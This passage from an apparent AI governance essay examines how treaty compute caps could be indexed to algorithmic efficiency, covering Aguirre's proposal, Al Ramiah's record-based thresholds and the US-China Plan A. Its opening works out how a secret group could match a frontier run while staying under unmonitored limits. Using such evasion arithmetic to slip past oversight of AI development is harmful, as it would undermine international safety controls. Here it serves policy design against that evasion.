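Research that violates the treaty is harder to deal with. A secret group could keep improving its methods while the efficiency of approved methods stayed constant, and no index based on declared runs would show the change. With methods 100 times as efficient as those in lawful use, the group could match a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding the limit of 10²² FLOP for unmonitored runs. If the efficiency of its methods tripled each year, reaching that point would take a little over four years. One large discovery could shorten that time considerably.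 Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2.

Illicit progress might be slower than that. Barnett (2025) argues that compute limits may slow algorithmic progress because researchers need compute to test new methods. But sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the treaty would still leave room for many small experiments.

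### Other adjustable limits

*Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre's proposal, also allows for changing technology. An international agency would agree on compute limits with the member countries, and the proposal's website says the agency could act "to compensate for better algorithms." The published example doesn't name a reference developer, so the agency would presumably choose one. Aguirre's example cap is higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, but the three candidates would keep the same proportions as before. If that cap were right for the published recipe in the five-developer example, the leader's index would give 6.7×10²⁶ FLOP and the median's 1.33×10²⁷.

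Under Aguirre's counting rules, a small model's compute total includes the compute of any larger model whose outputs helped train it. Distillation therefore would not distort an index that used the same rules. However, a developer that used another company's model might not know how much compute to add.

Al Ramiah and colleagues come closer to naming a reference, because they would adjust their threshold whenever a model set a new record for efficiency. That rule would follow catch-up progress. MIRI's best estimate of that progress is about 20× a year, which would lower a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP to 5×10²³ after one year. An index based on the progress that all developers share, at 2.3× a year, would lower the cap only to 4.3×10²⁴. If a developer set the record with a secret method, the regulator might not learn of the record until the developer disclosed its training compute.

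Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China from the AI 2040 project, addresses secrecy more directly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says it would require data centers that train frontier models to publish their model designs and training methods. In the five-developer example, the leader's method would become the best published recipe, raising the published-recipe index from 4 to 6. A training cap based on that index would fall from 2.5×10²⁵ to 1.67×10²⁵ FLOP, with no overshoot. The median would catch up as other developers adopted the method. If inspectors could enforce mandatory publication, it would also prevent laboratories from keeping a discovery secret to avoid a lower cap.

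Plan A limits the growth of total compute production to fourfold a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*. A limit on total compute needs a different reference from a cap on single training runs. The total effective compute of all developers is

total effective compute = total FLOP × compute-weighted average efficiency

If that average tripled each year while total FLOP quadrupled, total effective compute would grow twelvefold. To hold that growth to fourfold, the two countries would have to limit growth in total FLOP to a third each year. The compute-weighted average is therefore the right reference for a limit on the industry's total effective compute. Such a limit wouldn't prevent a developer from putting much of its share into one very large model, so the countries would still need a separate cap on individual runs.

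The two countries would also have to agree on how to divide the total. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that limits based on population and limits based on existing stocks would favor different sides. *AI 2040*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan has no actual decision-making procedures. Without them, both governments could learn from full publication how efficient the leading methods were and still be unable to agree on a new limit.
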